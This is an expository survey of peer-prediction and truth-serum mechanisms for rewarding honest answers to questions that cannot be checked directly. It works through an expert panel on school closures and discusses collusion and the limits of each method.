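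The payer can estimate the error rates from many similar questions without knowing any correct answers. With the school panel's numbers, one randomly chosen colleague says "yes" 80% of the time, two both say "yes" 68% of the time, and three all say "yes" 59.6% of the time. These frequencies give three equations for the share of true claims and the two error rates. The frequencies would be the same if only 20% of the claims were true and colleagues tended to get the answers backward, so the payer must also know whether more than half of the claims are true.

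The full method collects probabilities and uses a weighted coin toss to turn another respondent's probability into a "yes" or "no". With enough questions and respondents, honesty is the best strategy even if some other respondents lie, as long as their reports still carry information about the truth and they use the same strategy on every question. In tests on 14 sets of human forecasts, Liu and colleagues found that the method's scores tracked forecasters' true accuracy better than existing peer-based methods did.

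The method is less suitable for a single school closure, since the payer needs many comparable claims to estimate the error rates. It also needs colleagues whose errors are independent. Suppose the claims are that certain published experiments would replicate, and every respondent says "yes" only to the famous ones. Two or three colleagues then all say "yes" as often as any one of them does, so the equations give error rates of zero. The payer would conclude that the panel makes no errors and would reward forecasts of which experiments are famous.

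### A checkable question alongside the uncheckable one

In *Honesty via Choice-Matching*, Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019) group respondents by their uncheckable answers instead of scoring those answers. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and does a task that the payer can score, such as predicting how others will answer. The payment depends on the respondent's own task score and the average score of those who chose the same answer.

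On the school panel, respondents whose honest answer is "yes" predict that 85% of the others will say "yes", while those whose honest answer is "no" predict 60%. Someone in the "no" group considers 60% the best available prediction, so they expect that group to score better. If the payer deducts $100 times the squared error, they expect to lose an extra $100 × (0.85 − 0.60)², or $6.25, by joining the "yes" group. Someone whose honest answer is "yes" expects to lose the same extra amount by joining the "no" group.

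The method rewards honesty because people who share an answer also make similar predictions. The Tinbergen Institute's *Honesty via Choice-Matching* (2017), the abstract of a talk on the method, states the condition as sufficiently similar beliefs among respondents with the same truthful answer. But a respondent whose true answer is "no" and who thinks 85% of the panel will say "yes" expects to earn more by answering "yes".

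Respondents must also believe that people's answers are related to their predictions. Otherwise, they have no reason to expect a better payment from the honest group.

### Forecasts of existential risk

Substitutes are especially attractive for questions about threats to humanity's survival, because forecasters can be rewarded before any catastrophe makes the rewards worthless. *Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one, which asks forecasters to predict another team's answer. Forecasters who answer a question about a pandemic 25 years ahead would then learn within days how well they did on the reciprocal question. The paper treats these scores as a "silver standard", to be trusted only as far as they help on questions that do resolve. Forecasts about the effects of policies would have no such check, and the paper warns that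 agreement between teams on them may reflect "shared misconceptions".

Penalties for rare events are as small here as in ordinary forecasting, and they apply to anyone who disagrees with the other team. If that team's median is 1%, someone who believes the probability is 10% and reports it loses 81 cents under a $100 squared-error scheme, and may also damage their reputation as a forecaster.

That is a poor incentive when the dissenter knows something the others don't. For example, a virologist's unpublished experiment might suggest that a dangerous virus spreads more easily than anyone thought. Sharing the result with both teams would let it influence the median, but publishing it might help someone misuse the virus. If the virologist keeps it secret, the forecast that earns the highest reward is the one they would have made without the experiment.

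## How can answers be scored against other people's answers?

A payer can also compare people's answers without rewarding closeness. On the school panel, a respondent with a "no" signal expects 60% of colleagues to have a "yes", while a respondent with a "yes" expects 85%. If a payment rule makes "no" pay better for someone who expects 60% and "yes" pay better for someone who expects 85%, self-interested respondents will reveal their signals. Methods that pay respondents by how their answers relate to other people's are called *peer prediction*.

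In the examples below, respondents answer "yes" or "no" instead of giving a probability, and an honest answer is one that matches the signal.

### Paying for agreement

The simplest method, *output agreement*, rewards two respondents if they give the same answer. One example is the ESP Game, in which two players look at the same image online, type words that describe it, and score points when both have typed the same word. According to Waggoner and Chen, the game has collected labels for over a hundred million images.

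Output agreement fails on the school panel. Suppose a match pays $1 and the colleagues answer honestly. A respondent with a "no" expects 60 cents from answering "yes" and 40 cents from answering "no". A respondent with a "yes" expects 85 cents from answering "yes" and 15 cents from answering "no". Everyone does best by answering "yes", so the payer can't tell who has seen evidence against the claim.

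Paying for agreement fails here because the panel starts with a strong opinion. If everyone had started with a probability of 50% instead of 80%, a respondent with a "no" would expect only 47% of colleagues to have a "yes", and so would expect to earn more by answering honestly. With these signals, paying for agreement rewards honesty for any starting probability between 10% and 60%.

*Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) calls beliefs *self-dominating* when each person thinks a colleague most likely observed the same thing they did. This is a reasonable assumption for people who measure the temperature in the same place at the same time. It fails when nearly everyone expects the same answer, which is also when the payer would learn most from a different one.

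Even a respondent who knows the answer may have to hide it. In an example from Waggoner and Chen, two players must say whether a quantity has the value A or B. The value is A in one situation, which has a 40% chance, and B in two others, which have chances of 35% and 25%. The first player always knows the value. The second recognizes only the 25% situation and otherwise thinks A is slightly more likely.

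When the value is B, the first player sees a 58% chance that the second player will say A, and so says A too. The second player can work this out, so their best answer is A even when they are certain that the value is B. Both players end up always saying A, although B was more likely from the start.

### Turning an answer into a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed the original peer prediction method, with product reviews and grant panels in mind. The payer treats each answer as a forecast of what a colleague will say. On the school panel, "yes" becomes a forecast that the colleague will say "yes" with probability 0.85, and "no" becomes a forecast that the colleague will say "yes" with probability 0.60. The payer then uses a proper scoring rule to score the forecast against the colleague's actual answer.

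One suitable rule is the quadratic score,

2q(x) − (the sum of the squares of all the forecast probabilities),

where q(x) is the probability that the forecast gave to the colleague's actual answer x. This equals one minus Brier's original loss, so higher is better. The possible payments are these:

| Respondent's answer | Forecast for the colleague | Score if the colleague says "yes" | Score if the colleague says "no" |
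|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 85% "yes", 15% "no" | 0.955 | −0.445 |
| "No" | 60% "yes", 40% "no" | 0.680 | 0.280 |

A respondent whose honest answer is "no" believes there is a 60% chance that the colleague will say "yes". Answering "no" therefore has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.680 + 0.4 × 0.280 = 0.52, while a false "yes" has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.955 − 0.4 × 0.445 = 0.395. For a respondent whose honest answer is "yes", the expected score is 0.745 for answering honestly and 0.62 for lying.

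Someone who answers "no" earns more when the colleague says "yes", because the payer has turned "no" into a forecast that the colleague will probably say "yes". The respondent can report their signal without doing any of this arithmetic, as long as they trust the payer to do it correctly and expect the colleague to be honest.

The method requires different signals to imply different forecasts about the colleague, a condition that Miller and colleagues call *stochastic relevance*. The condition would fail if a "yes" were equally likely whether the claim was true or false. The two rows of the table would then be identical, and respondents would gain nothing from honesty. Miller and colleagues prove that when signals do depend on the truth, the condition fails only by coincidence.

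Rewarding honesty is not enough if finding out the answer takes work. A respondent who looks at no evidence can answer "yes" and expect a score of 0.675, while one who looks and answers honestly expects 0.70. If reading the evidence takes effort worth $10, the payer must multiply the scores by more than 400 to make reading it worthwhile. The best and worst payments then differ by at least $560. The payer can add a fixed sum so that nobody owes money, and can reduce the role of luck by scoring each answer against several colleagues' answers and paying the average.

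A large enough multiplier can also outweigh a respondent's interest in the decision. Lying lowers a respondent's score by 0.125 on average, so with a multiplier of 400 it costs $50. That loss would deter an adviser for whom a false "yes" is worth $40, but not one whose career depends on keeping the schools closed. Miller and colleagues add that payments large enough to overcome such interests may also lead people to put in more effort than the answer is worth.

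Reviews often arrive one at a time, so the payer can score each reviewer against the next one and update the forecast after every review. But the last reviewer has no successor, and so has no reason to be honest. That removes the previous reviewer's reason too, and so on back to the first. Miller and colleagues solve this by having the last three reviewers answer without seeing each other's reviews. With ten reviewers, the payer scores number 8 against number 9, number 9 against number 10, and number 10 against number 8.

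### What the payer must already know

To turn "no" into a forecast of 60%, the payer must know what the panel believed before it saw any evidence, and how often each signal occurs when the claim is true and when it is false. If those figures are wrong, the method may reward lying. With forecasts of 85% for "yes" and 60% for "no", respondents do best by choosing the answer whose forecast is closer to what they expect, which is "yes" above 72.5% and "no" below it.

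If the panel really started with a probability of 0.95, a respondent with a "no" would expect 78% of colleagues to have a "yes", and would earn more by answering "yes". If the panel started at 0.4, a respondent with a "yes" would expect only 70% to have a "yes", and would earn more by answering "no".

For product reviews, the payer can estimate these figures from past ratings. A film site, for example, can calculate what share of its films nearly everyone liked and what share divided the audience. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that a new subject has no such record, and give the example of a research agency's first call for proposals on homeland security. They suggest letting respondents report their initial beliefs too, preferably before seeing what they are judging, because afterwards they may revise those beliefs without noticing. This is hard to arrange when a ministry asks epidemiologists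 about school closures, because they have already been reading about them for months.

The payer must know more when reviewers differ in taste or training. If economists on a review panel tend to like economics proposals and computer scientists tend to like computer science ones, "good" from an economist implies a different forecast from "good" from a computer scientist. The payer needs separate figures for each type of reviewer, or at least an estimate of how many of each type there are.

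### Paying more for rarer answers

The *peer truth serum* of Faltings and colleagues needs much less information. It pays people when their answers match, but divides the payment by the answer's usual frequency. If 80% of answers to such questions are "yes", two people who both answer "yes" earn 1/0.8 = 1.25 each, and two who both answer "no" earn 1/0.2 = 5 each.

A respondent whose honest answer is "no" has a 40% chance of matching a colleague by reporting it, which earns 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 on average. Falsely answering "yes" earns 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75. A respondent whose honest answer is "yes" earns an average of 1.06 by reporting it and 0.75 by lying. Someone who hasn't looked at the evidence expects exactly 1.0 from either answer, so the payer can subtract 1.0 from every payment to make guessing earn nothing on average.

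The peer truth serum requires the payer to know only the usual frequency of each answer, and it allows respondents to draw stronger or weaker conclusions from the same signal. For example, an epidemiologist whose signal is "no" but who distrusts the data might lower the expected share of "yes" answers only from 80% to 78%. The original peer prediction method would reward this person for answering "yes", because 78% is still above its dividing line of 72.5%. Under the peer truth serum, the honest answer has an expected payment of 0.22/0.2 = 1.1, compared with 0.78/0.8 = 0.975 for a false "yes".

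Faltings and colleagues rely on a condition they call *self-predicting*, which requires a person's observation to raise the expected frequency of that same observation by a larger factor than that of any other. When there are only two possible answers, this means that seeing a "no" makes a person expect more "no" answers from others. With more than two, the condition can fail if, for example, someone whose evidence suggests that closures saved "a few" lives takes this as an even stronger sign that colleagues with better data will say "many".

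In practice, the usual frequency comes from earlier answers, which the payer publishes and updates as new ones arrive. On the school panel, any published figure between 60% and 85% for "yes" rewards honesty, provided the colleagues are honest. If the payer has no earlier answers and starts at 50%, a respondent whose honest answer is "no" expects 0.8 for saying so and 1.2 for falsely answering "yes".

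Faltings and colleagues argue that such lies are "helpful" because they push the published figure toward what respondents believe the true frequency to be. They prove that the published frequencies still converge to the true ones if the respondents start with a common prior that is right about which published figures are too high and which too low. If the respondents are wrong about this, their lies move the figures in the wrong direction. The guarantee also holds only over a long series of answers, so it doesn't help a ministry that asks one panel one question.

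### Two respondents with the same beliefs

No payment rule can avoid this problem if it uses only the answers and the payer doesn't know the prior. For example, a respondent who starts out believing the claim with probability 0.8 and receives a "no" ends up believing it with probability 0.4 and expecting 60% of colleagues to have a "yes". A respondent on a more skeptical panel who starts at about 0.23 and receives a "yes" ends up with the same two beliefs.

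Both respondents have the same beliefs about what their colleagues will say, so if the colleagues on both panels are honest, both expect the same payment as each other for "yes", and likewise for "no". If one strictly prefers the honest answer, the other strictly prefers to lie. Radanovic and Faltings (2013) prove a general version of this result in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*, and it holds even when everyone's beliefs are self-predicting. A payer who doesn't know the prior needs to ask respondents for more than an answer.

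### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, added a second question that asks each respondent to predict what percentage of people will give each answer. The *Bayesian truth serum* gives high scores to answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted, so an answer can score well even if few people give it.

The total score has two parts. The *information score* for answering k is

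log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ),

where x̄ₖ is the share of people who actually gave answer k, and ȳₖ is the average of everyone's predictions for that share. The average is a geometric mean, calculated by averaging the logarithms of the predictions. If 30% of people give an answer and the average prediction was 20%, everyone who gave it scores log(1.5), or about 0.41 with natural logarithms.

The *prediction score* rewards accurate predictions of the other answers. For a respondent who predicts a share yₖ for each answer k, it is

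the sum over all answers of x̄ₖ log(yₖ / x̄ₖ).

A perfect prediction scores zero, and any other scores less. This is a form of the logarithmic scoring rule, so respondents do best by reporting what they actually expect.

On a large school panel, everyone with a "yes" predicts 85% "yes" and everyone with a "no" predicts 60%. The honest panel's results are these:

| | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
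| Share who answer "no" | 10% | 60% |
| Average prediction for "no" | 16.5% | 27.0% |
| Information score for "no" | −0.50 | 0.80 |
| Share who answer "yes" | 90% | 40% |
| Average prediction for "yes" | 82.1% | 69.0% |
| Information score for "yes" | 0.09 | −0.54 |

A respondent whose honest answer is "no" believes the claim with probability 0.4. Their expected score is therefore 0.4 × (−0.50) + 0.6 × 0.80, or about 0.28, for answering honestly and about −0.29 for a false "yes". A respondent whose honest answer is "yes" expects about 0.03 for honesty and −0.37 for lying. Honest predictions also have higher expected scores. A respondent whose honest answer is "no" expects a prediction score of −0.14 for the honest 60% and −0.32 for copying the 85% that other people predict.

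The payer doesn't need to know that the panel started with a probability of 0.8. If everyone had started at 0.95, their predictions would have been different, and under the same formula a respondent with a "no" would expect 0.17 from answering honestly and −0.15 from lying.

### Why people in the minority expect a good score

Respondents whose answer is "no" expect to be outnumbered, but they still expect a good score because they think the panel will underestimate how common their answer is. They expect 40% of the panel to answer "no" and to predict 40% for that answer. They expect the other 60% to answer "yes" and to predict only 15% for "no". The average prediction they expect for "no" is therefore 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 40% = 25%, which is below the 40% they expect to give that answer.

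Respondents who answer "yes" also expect their own answer to be more common than the panel predicts. They expect 85% of the panel to say "yes" and the average prediction to be about 81%. (The formula uses geometric means instead of these ordinary averages, but the conclusion is the same.) The two groups can't both be right, but each is reasoning correctly from its own evidence.

Each person's own signal is a sample of one from the panel, so someone with a "no" has evidence that people get "no" signals, which colleagues with a "yes" lack. The same reasoning applies to private facts. In the slides for a 2019 talk, *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research*, Prelec gives the example of a survey that asks whether people have had more than twenty sexual partners in the past year. Those who have will probably think this is more common than others do, so they can expect their honest answer to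 be surprisingly common even if they know it is rare.

### What the theorem says

Prelec proved that honest answers and honest predictions together form a strict equilibrium, in which anyone who is dishonest while the others are honest expects a lower score. The proof assumes that the group is infinitely large, so that no single person affects the averages. It also assumes that respondents share a prior about how common each signal is, that people with the same signal draw the same conclusion from it, that people with different signals have different expectations, and that respondents care only about their scores. Honesty need not be the only equilibrium, since everyone would score the same if the whole panel consistently swapped "yes" and "no".

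Prelec's slides also show that, in the honest equilibrium, each person's total score equals the logarithm of the probability they gave to the way the signals turned out, plus an amount that is the same for everyone. On the school panel, if the claim is true, respondents with a "yes" score 0.08 in total and those with a "no" score −0.73. The difference of 0.81 equals log(0.9/0.4), which is what the ordinary logarithmic scoring rule would have produced if the payer had known that the claim was true. If the claim is false, respondents with a "no" score higher by log(0.6/0.1), or 1.79.

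The payer gets this result without learning the truth because, on a large honest panel, the share of "no" answers is 10% if the claim is true and 60% if it is false. The payer doesn't know which share corresponds to a true claim, but the respondents do, and their predictions reflect it. The "surprisingly popular" method uses the same comparison between actual and predicted answers to choose among a crowd's answers. The scoring depends on respondents having the right model of how evidence relates to truth. If a popular but flawed study misled most of the panel in a way that nobody anticipated, the method would reward those it misled.

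The common prior matters too. Suppose one respondent started at 0.95 while the rest of the panel started at 0.8. After a "no" signal, this person still believes the claim with probability 0.76. They expect −0.19 from answering "no" and −0.06 from "yes", so they expect to do better by lying. The method can work when the payer doesn't know the panel's shared prior, but it may fail when one member's prior differs.

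The wording of the question also matters. If the ministry asks "Did closing the schools save lives?", that respondent, who believes the claim with probability 0.76 despite having a "no" signal, can sincerely answer "yes". Prelec's theorem assumes that each signal corresponds to a different answer. If everyone on a panel started out believing the claim with probability 0.95, all the sincere answers would be "yes", and the ministry would learn nothing about the signals. It should instead ask whether the evidence each respondent examined pointed toward lives saved.

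### Panels of three

Most expert panels are small. Prelec also gave a version of the formula for finite groups, but the minimum group size depends on the prior, which the payer doesn't know. In *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, Witkowski and Parkes (2014) give an example with three respondents, one of whom expects a score of −0.45 for answering honestly and 0.30 for giving the opposite answer.

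The same thing happens on a school panel of three. The finite formula adds one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no" to the real answers to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. When it compares a respondent with one of the two colleagues, only the other colleague's real answer counts. If that answer is "yes", the share of "yes" answers is two-thirds, below the 85% that this colleague predicted. If it is "no", the share is one-third, below the predicted 60%. "Yes" therefore always looks less common than predicted, so everyone scores better by answering "no".

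Witkowski and Parkes's method works with any group of three or more, but only for questions with two possible answers. Suppose the payer wants to score Amir's answer with the help of two colleagues, Ben and Carla. All three give an answer and predict the share of "yes" answers. The payer moves Ben's prediction up if Amir answered "yes" or down if he answered "no". The size of the move is the distance from Ben's prediction to 0% or 100%, whichever is closer. The payer then scores the adjusted prediction as a forecast of Carla's answer, using a quadratic rule.

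If Ben has a "yes" and predicts 85%, Amir's answer changes this forecast to 100% if he says "yes" or 70% if he says "no". If Ben has a "no" and predicts 60%, the forecast becomes 100% or 20%. Suppose Amir has a "no". If he knew that Ben had a "yes", he would give Carla a 70% chance of saying "yes", so he would expect a better score from the 70% forecast than from 100%. If he knew that Ben had a "no", he would give Carla a 45% chance, which is closer to 20% than to 100%. So "no" is Amir's better answer whichever signal Ben has. Averaging over Ben's possible signals, Amir expects a score of 0.75 for answering "no" and 0.60 for answering "yes". If Amir had a "yes" instead, he would expect 0.85 for answering "yes" and 0.81 for answering "no".

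The method works because Ben's prediction uses only Ben's signal. Taking Amir's signal into account would raise the prediction if that signal is a "yes" and lower it if it is a "no", and an honest answer from Amir makes the payer move the prediction in that direction. The quadratic rule matters because it always gives a higher expected score to whichever available forecast is closer to what the respondent believes, which the logarithmic rule doesn't always do.

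Amir also receives a quadratic score for his own prediction of Carla's answer. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so nobody can lose money. But under Prelec's formula, someone who predicts that nobody will give a particular answer scores minus infinity if anyone does.

Radanovic and Faltings extended the idea to questions with more than two answers. Their rule pays a respondent only for matching a colleague, and divides the payment by the share that this colleague predicted for the answer. On the school panel, a respondent with a "no" has a 40% chance of being paired with a colleague who also has a "no" and who predicted 40% for it. Answering honestly earns this respondent 0.40/0.40 = 1 on average, while a false "yes" earns 0.60/0.85 = 0.71. A respondent with a "yes" also earns an average of 1 by answering honestly, but only 0.15/0.40 = 0.38 by lying. The colleague's prediction replaces the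 published frequency used in the peer truth serum, so the method needs neither earlier answers nor a large group.

This version again requires self-predicting beliefs, which here means that people who have a given signal expect it to be more common than anyone else does. It can also produce very large payments. If two people give an answer that both predicted only 1% would give, each earns 100 times the base amount. Radanovic and Faltings prove that, with three or more possible answers, any method that scores answers and predictions separately needs some restriction on beliefs. In *Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals* (2014), they propose another mechanism that doesn't need the extra restriction and can handle continuous quantities when beliefs are smooth enough.

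All of these versions ask for predictions, which take more work as the number of possible answers grows. Faltings and colleagues object that the predictions can contain far more information than the answer the payer wants. A hotel guest asked for a rating from one to five stars would also have to estimate what percentage of guests will choose each rating. Prelec's list of later methods includes Aurélien Baillon's "Bayesian markets" (2018), which drop the prediction question but work only on questions with two possible answers. Lehmann suggests that simple, intuitive methods may be easier to test and use.

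### Evidence that no colleague shares

All these methods depend on a link between one respondent's evidence and other people's answers. Waggoner and Chen prove that no method can strictly reward honesty in every case without assumptions about what respondents know. In their proof, one informed expert has colleagues who have seen no evidence. The colleagues' reports don't depend on the truth, so if "yes" is the expert's best answer when the evidence supports the claim, it is also the best answer when the evidence contradicts it.

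In less extreme cases, the incentive to be honest shrinks as the link weakens. Under the original peer prediction method with the quadratic score, lying lowers the expected score by twice the square of the difference between the two forecasts. On the school panel the forecasts differ by 25 percentage points, so a multiplier of 400 makes a lie cost $50 on average. If an epidemiologist had evidence that shifted the expected answers of colleagues by only one percentage point, the payer would need a multiplier of 250,000 to make a lie cost the same amount, and if the evidence didn't shift them at all, no multiplier would be large enough.

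## Can respondents earn more by agreeing on a false answer?

Peer prediction rewards honesty if colleagues are honest, but respondents can also agree in advance to ignore the evidence. On the school panel, the original peer prediction method pays each respondent 0.955 if everyone answers "yes". An honest panel averages 0.70, because any pair of answers other than two "yes" answers pays less. Nobody gains by breaking the agreement, since answering "no" when a colleague says "yes" pays 0.680. Agreeing on "no" is also an equilibrium, though it pays only 0.280.

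Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings proved in 2005 that when two people answer one yes-or-no question, any rule that rewards honesty using only their two answers has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more than honesty. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues report this result in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016).

In the school panel, honesty is the best reply to an honest colleague only if the rule pays more for matching the colleague than for contradicting them, whichever answer the colleague gives. An honest colleague says "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, and an honest respondent sometimes fails to match. The average payment for honesty is therefore less than 80% of the payment when both say "yes" plus 20% of the payment when both say "no". At least one of those two payments must be higher than the honest average, so respondents could earn more by agreeing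 to always give that answer.

Paying more for rare answers can make it more tempting to agree on a false one. Under the peer truth serum, if the published frequency of "yes" is 80%, members of an honest panel earn 1.25 each on average, while members of a panel that agrees on "no" earn 5 each. Updating the published frequency would shrink this advantage, but only over a long series of questions.

Removing uninformative equilibria is nearly impossible. Waggoner and Chen prove that every method with a finite list of permitted answers has at least one. If respondents had no evidence and chose their answers only to earn money, John Nash's theorem guarantees that their game would have an equilibrium, although they might have to choose at random. If they then receive evidence and all but one ignore it and keep playing that equilibrium, the last one can't use their evidence to predict the others'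 answers, and so has no reason to use it either. A designer can, however, make these equilibria pay badly.

### Comparing answers to different questions

In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh found a way to do this when the payer has many similar questions. Suppose the ministry asks about school closures in many cities, and the school panel's probabilities apply to each city separately. The payer picks a city that both Amir and Ben have judged, and gives each of them $1 if their answers match. It then picks a second city that Amir judged and a third that Ben judged, and takes $1 from each of them if Amir's answer for the second city matches Ben's answer for the third. Neither knows beforehand how the payer will use each city.

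Two honest respondents give the same answer about the same city 76% of the time, because both have a "yes" in 68% of cases and both have a "no" in 8%. They give the same answer about different cities 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), because "yes" is common. Honesty therefore earns 0.76 − 0.68 = 0.08, or 8 cents on average. If both always say "yes", they always match, whether on the same city or on different cities, so they earn nothing. They also earn nothing if each answers at random.

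The 8 cents is an average, and individual payments vary widely. In any one comparison, an honest respondent wins a dollar about 24% of the time and loses a dollar about 16% of the time. If a careful judgment takes $10 worth of effort per city, and each payment uses two of a respondent's judgments, the payer must multiply the payments by 250 to cover that effort. Honest respondents would then sometimes lose $250 on a comparison. Averaging payments over many comparisons reduces this risk.

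The method also assumes that respondents approach every question the same way. Faltings thinks this may be true of sensors and other automated sources but not of people who write reviews. A 2023 variant by Yichi Zhang and Grant Schoenebeck compares Amir's answer about the first city with a colleague's answer about a different city, so Amir needs to judge only one city and can't treat the bonus and penalty questions differently.

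### Questions with more than two answers

With two possible answers, no joint strategy pays more than honesty under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, as long as one respondent seeing an answer makes another more likely to see it too. With more than two, respondents can earn more by agreeing to report similar answers as the same one. If two graders mark essays from one to five, an essay that one thinks deserves a one will often look like a two to the other. They can match more often by agreeing to report both grades as "one".

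Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule is safe from merging if one student's grade for a piece of work makes each of the other possible grades less likely from a second student. Shnayder and colleagues looked for this pattern in 325,523 grades that students in 17 online courses had given each other's work, covering 104 grading questions. They found it in only about a third of the questions with three possible grades and in none with more.

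Their remedy, *correlated agreement*, also rewards near misses. The payer lists every pair of answers and counts a pair as a match if two graders give it more often on the same question than on different questions. A one and a two then count as a match, so graders don't need to lie to match.

Honest respondents earn, on average, the total excess frequency of all these pairs. On the school panel, "yes" with "yes" has an excess of 0.04 (0.68 − 0.64), and so does "no" with "no" (0.08 − 0.04), for the same total of 0.08 as before. Respondents who use any other strategy are in effect paid for a different set of pairs. No set can have a higher total, because the honest set includes every pair with a positive excess and none with a negative one.

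The payer can use the answers themselves to estimate which pairs count, but the number of questions needed for a given guarantee grows with the cube of the number of possible answers. The method also can't always distinguish similar answers. If other respondents tend to give the same set of answers for an ape as for a monkey, calling every ape a monkey pays as much as answering honestly. Answering without looking at the picture still earns nothing.

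### Paying for shared information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, explain why these repairs work. Their idea is to pay respondents for how much their answers reveal about a colleague's answers. One measure of this is *mutual information*,

the sum over all pairs of answers a and b of P(a, b) log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

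where P(a, b) is how often the two answers occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are how often each occurs overall. The sum is zero if the answers are unrelated.

Garbling an answer means replacing it with something computed from it, with or without added randomness, and this can't increase mutual information. A lie is a kind of garbling, because the respondent starts from a signal and reports something else. The table shows what Amir earns from different strategies if Ben is honest.

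| Amir's strategy | Same-question minus cross-question agreement | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.08 | 0.028 |
| Reports half of his "no" signals as "yes" | 0.04 | 0.012 |
| Always says "yes" | 0 | 0 |
| Always says the opposite of his signal | −0.08 | 0.028 |

The Bayesian truth serum fits this framework too. Kong and Schoenebeck show that its information score, on average, measures how much one respondent's answer reveals about the whole panel's answers, beyond what another respondent already knows. On a large school panel, honest respondents average about 0.08 on this score. If everyone says "yes" and predicts that everyone will say "yes", the score is log(1/1) = 0.

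However, the honest panel loses the same 0.08 on its prediction scores, while the unanimous panel loses nothing because it predicts perfectly. If the two scores have equal weight, both panels average zero. The honest panel earns more only if the payer gives the information score more weight than the prediction score.

Mutual information also depends on frequencies, which the payer must estimate from answers to many questions. Faltings notes that the general proofs for such methods hold only with unlimited data, and that attempts at a usable analysis for smaller samples "have not been fruitful".

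### Panels that invert their answers

In the last row of the table, Amir always reports the opposite of his signal. This leaves the mutual information unchanged, because anyone who knew he was doing it could recover every signal. The agreement rule penalizes him if he does this alone. But if Ben does it too, their reports match as often as before, and the ministry would pay each of them the same 0.08 as for honest reports while taking every answer to mean its opposite.

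Kong and Schoenebeck prove that if the payer knows nothing about the frequencies to expect, no method can always pay a panel more for honest answers than for inverted ones. Suppose 80% of one panel's signals are "yes", and a second panel is its mirror image, with 80% "no". If the first panel inverts its answers, the payer sees exactly what the second would report honestly, so the first earns the second's honest payment. Likewise, the second panel earns the first's honest payment by inverting. If honesty always paid strictly more, each panel's honest payment would have to exceed the other's, which is impossible.

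A payer can spot the inversion if they know that most honest answers should be "yes" or can check a few answers. Kong and Schoenebeck consider inversion unnatural and risky, and note that it takes as much work as honesty. Shnayder and colleagues add that it requires coordination and pays nothing extra. A fixed answer is more tempting because respondents can give it without working out the honest one.

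### Can honesty be best whatever the others do?

Under a proper scoring rule with a known outcome, honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is best whatever anyone else does. Peer comparison on a single question can't make honesty dominant without ceasing to reward answers altogether.

Suppose honesty were dominant, meaning that no other answer could pay more, whatever colleagues said. If every colleague says "yes" regardless of the evidence, a respondent whose honest answer is "yes" must earn at least as much from "yes" as from "no", and one whose honest answer is "no" must earn at least as much from "no" as from "yes". The payer can't see which answer is honest, so both respondents face the same two payments, which must therefore be equal. The same argument works for any other set of colleagues' answers, so a respondent's own answer can never affect the payment.

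Some multi-question methods are nevertheless called "dominantly truthful". Kong and Schoenebeck define this to mean that honesty pays at least as much as any other strategy, whatever strategies the other respondents use. This assumes that the others answer each question using only their signal for that question and use the same strategy throughout. Other strategies can tie with honesty. For example, if the others all give a fixed answer, honesty and lying both earn nothing. Inverting one's answers earns as much as honesty whatever the others do.

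Surrogate scoring is claimed to offer a similar guarantee under similar conditions. Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021) describe that guarantee as approximate in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*. These results are useful, but they don't protect a payer against respondents who coordinate on something other than their signals.

### What the payer still has to know

Asking many questions reduces what the payer must know about respondents, but doesn't eliminate it. Zheng and colleagues give a test that any method must pass to make honesty strictly better than every other strategy, including inversion. In this test, the payer knows how often each combination of honest answers occurs, but someone has removed the labels from Amir's answers. The payer must be able to use those frequencies to put the labels back.

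On the school panel, Ben says "yes" 85% of the time when Amir gives one of his two unlabeled answers and 60% of the time when Amir gives the other. A payer who knows that honest answers tend to agree can label the first one "yes". But if the payer thinks honest answers might tend to disagree, no payment rule will settle which of Amir's answers means "yes".

Zheng and colleagues also find limits on what payers can ask for. They consider two respondents whose signals are independent once the truth is fixed, and a payer who is unsure how the signals are distributed. Suppose a closure could have saved no lives, a thousand lives or ten thousand lives, and the ministry wants only the expected number. If the ministry scores each answer separately, it can't strictly reward an honest report of that number alone. It has to ask for the probabilities of all three outcomes and calculate the expected number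 itself.

Zhang and Chen (2014), in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, prove that even with complete knowledge, if two signals lead a respondent to exactly the same beliefs about everyone else's signals, no method can make honesty strictly better for both. But the beliefs may differ subtly. For example, both signals might imply that 60% of colleagues have a "yes", while only one implies that colleagues will mostly agree with each other. A payer can use that difference by comparing each respondent with two colleagues at once.

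### Cheap cues that everyone can see

Under the multi-question rules, respondents can earn more than the honest payment by agreeing on a pattern of answers, although they earn nothing if they all give the same answer every time. Suppose the panel answers "yes" for cities whose names begin with A to M and "no" for the rest, and half the cities are in each group. The respondents always match on the same city and match half the time on different cities, so each earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.50. Without reading any mortality data, they each earn more than six times the honest payment.

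If everyone can see the cue without error, respondents on this panel earn more by following it than by answering honestly, as long as it marks more than about 4% of the cities. They may not need a secret agreement to do this. Students who grade essays, for example, can all see how long each essay is, and may expect the others to grade by length too.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that this weakness is unavoidable for methods that use only respondents' reports and don't require the payer to know how the signals are distributed. Such a method can't distinguish the evidence the payer wants from another pattern that respondents share. For every such method, there are situations in which everyone earns at least as much by reporting the other pattern, and someone earns more.

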